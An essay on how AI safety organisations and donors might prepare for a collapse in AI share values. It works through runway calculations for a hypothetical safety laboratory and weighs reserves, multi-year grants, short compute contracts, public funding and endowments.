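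Holding Anthropic shares has paid off so far. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that a funding round in February 2026 valued the company at $380 billion, and that it then let staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. *Most donors get risk wrong* reports that buyers couldn't get as many shares as they wanted because so many staff kept theirs. By November the company was worth about $1.5 trillion. FTX's creditors got about $1.3 billion in 2024 for an Anthropic stake that would now be worth tens of billions.

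These examples come from one very successful company. Shareholders who held on to WorldCom lost everything. *Most donors get risk wrong* advises large donors to take more risk with their grants and less with their wealth.

Owning AI shares can also create a conflict of interest, since donors might hesitate to fund campaigns that would make their shares less valuable. Coefficient Giving plans to invest in some AI and biosecurity companies, but by default it will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it doesn't profit from the policies it supports.

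A reasonable compromise is for donors to sell enough of their holdings to cover grants already promised and keep some of the rest. A donor who has promised $10 million a year for three years could set aside $30 million in cash or short-term government bonds. A later crash would affect only grants the donor had not yet promised, and the organisations already receiving money could keep paying their staff.

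### One laboratory in three collapses

An organisation's runway is how long it can operate on its reserves and remaining income:

runway = reserves ÷ (yearly costs − yearly income)

A hypothetical safety laboratory spends $20 million a year, including $6 million on computing, and has $15 million in reserve. It receives $10 million a year from a large foundation, $6 million from donors who own AI shares and $4 million from other sources.

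When AI shares crash, the donors stop giving. The foundation has promised two more years at the full amount, then halves its support. The laboratory's income therefore falls to $14 million for two years and $9 million after that, until funding fully recovers. All sums are in constant dollars. The table shows what happens to the laboratory if the collapse lasts two, seven or twenty years:

| Yearly spending | Two years | Seven years | Twenty years |
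|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $20 million | Survives with $3 million | Closes early in year 3 | Closes early in year 3 |
| $14 million from the start | Survives with $15 million | Closes after year 5 | Closes after year 5 |
| $14 million, then $10 million from year 3 | Survives with $15 million | Survives with $10 million | Closes after year 17 |
| $14 million, then $9 million from year 3 | Survives with $15 million | Survives with $15 million | Survives with $15 million |

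If the laboratory doesn't cut its spending, it loses $6 million a year for two years, leaving $3 million in reserve. The loss then grows to $11 million a year, and the reserve runs out in about three months.

Reserves alone can't solve this problem in a long collapse. To keep spending $20 million a year, the laboratory would need $67 million in reserve for a seven-year collapse and $210 million for a twenty-year one. These figures are somewhat high, because funding usually recovers partly before it returns to its peak. But few donors would give a laboratory ten times its yearly budget to hold in reserve.

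A two-year collapse and a twenty-year one can look the same in the first year. If the laboratory cuts its spending to $14 million and funding soon returns, it will have given up research it could have afforded. If it waits, it could spend $12 million of its reserve in two years and have too little left to reorganise.

A sensible plan is to make the first cut early and agree in advance on what would trigger the second. For example, the laboratory could prepare to cut its budget to $9 million if the foundation hasn't promised a full renewal by six months before its grant ends. That would leave less than half of the original budget, so the laboratory's managers should decide before the crash which teams they most want to save.

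### Plans for a short collapse

Reserves and multi-year grants work best in a collapse of about two years. Without the foundation's two-year promise, the laboratory's income would immediately fall to $9 million a year. If it kept spending $20 million a year, it would close after about sixteen months, before even the shortest collapse ended.

Some organisations already have this protection. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers have recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be untrustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

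A funder that promises money over several years may fail before paying it all, as FTX did. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, almost exactly a third of the $68 million, so Coefficient Giving may be paying one year at a time. An organisation in that position should ask whether the later payments depend on the funder's wealth, and count only money it has already received as part of its reserve.

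### Plans for a collapse of several years

In a longer collapse, a safety organisation with cash could hire people AI companies had laid off. Safety organisations now have to compete with those companies on pay, which is one reason Coefficient Giving is encouraging larger budgets. The opportunity might last several years, since software jobs took six years to recover after 2001. But some researchers would rather wait for another company job, and new hires would add to the organisation's costs when its income was lowest.

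Computing could also become cheaper, as internet access did after 2000. If computing prices halved, the invented laboratory could run the same experiments for $3 million less a year, which would cover half of its first cut. It would miss this saving if it had signed a long contract at boom prices.

To prepare for a crash, it's better to hold cash and sign short computing contracts. Buying chips now would be a mistake, because they would be cheaper during the crash.

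### Plans for a collapse of twenty years

To survive a very long collapse, a team needs a funder whose money doesn't depend on AI shares. Gene therapy had the NIH and charities, and neural network research had universities and Bell Labs. Neural network researchers could also manage with fairly cheap equipment, which fusion teams could not.

Safety researchers who study small models could probably continue their work through a downturn. Those who need to test the most advanced models would depend on AI companies for access, and a company short of money might have less staff time to help them. A laboratory that expects a long collapse should therefore keep some research that it can do on its own computers.

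Public funding is the most obvious long-term source, but the current grants are too small and too short. AI Forge's one-year awards would not keep a team together through even a two-year collapse. *After the AI Crash* proposes that Congress turn abandoned data centres into a public computing service and pay for AI research that companies stop funding. Legislators would need time to set this up, so safety organisations should build relationships with public funders while they still have other income. Governments may be hard to persuade while private donors are giving so much.

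Another possibility is an endowment, a fund that pays for work out of its investment returns. Suppose 200 core researchers cost $250,000 each per year, including overheads, or $50 million in total. If the investments earn 4% a year above inflation, an endowment of $1.25 billion could pay for the researchers indefinitely. That is about two thirds of this year's expected safety grants, but less than 1% of the $144 billion that Anthropic and its employees have set aside. The endowment should mostly hold investments other than AI shares, or a crash would shrink it just when it was needed.

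The case against an endowment is that the money may come too late. Coefficient Giving is spending quickly because it thinks AI could transform the world within a few years, and because organisations need time to hire and grow. If dangerous AI arrived in five years, an endowment that spent 4% a year would still have nearly all its money. Donors could reduce this risk by allowing the trustees to spend the whole fund if AI started advancing much faster.
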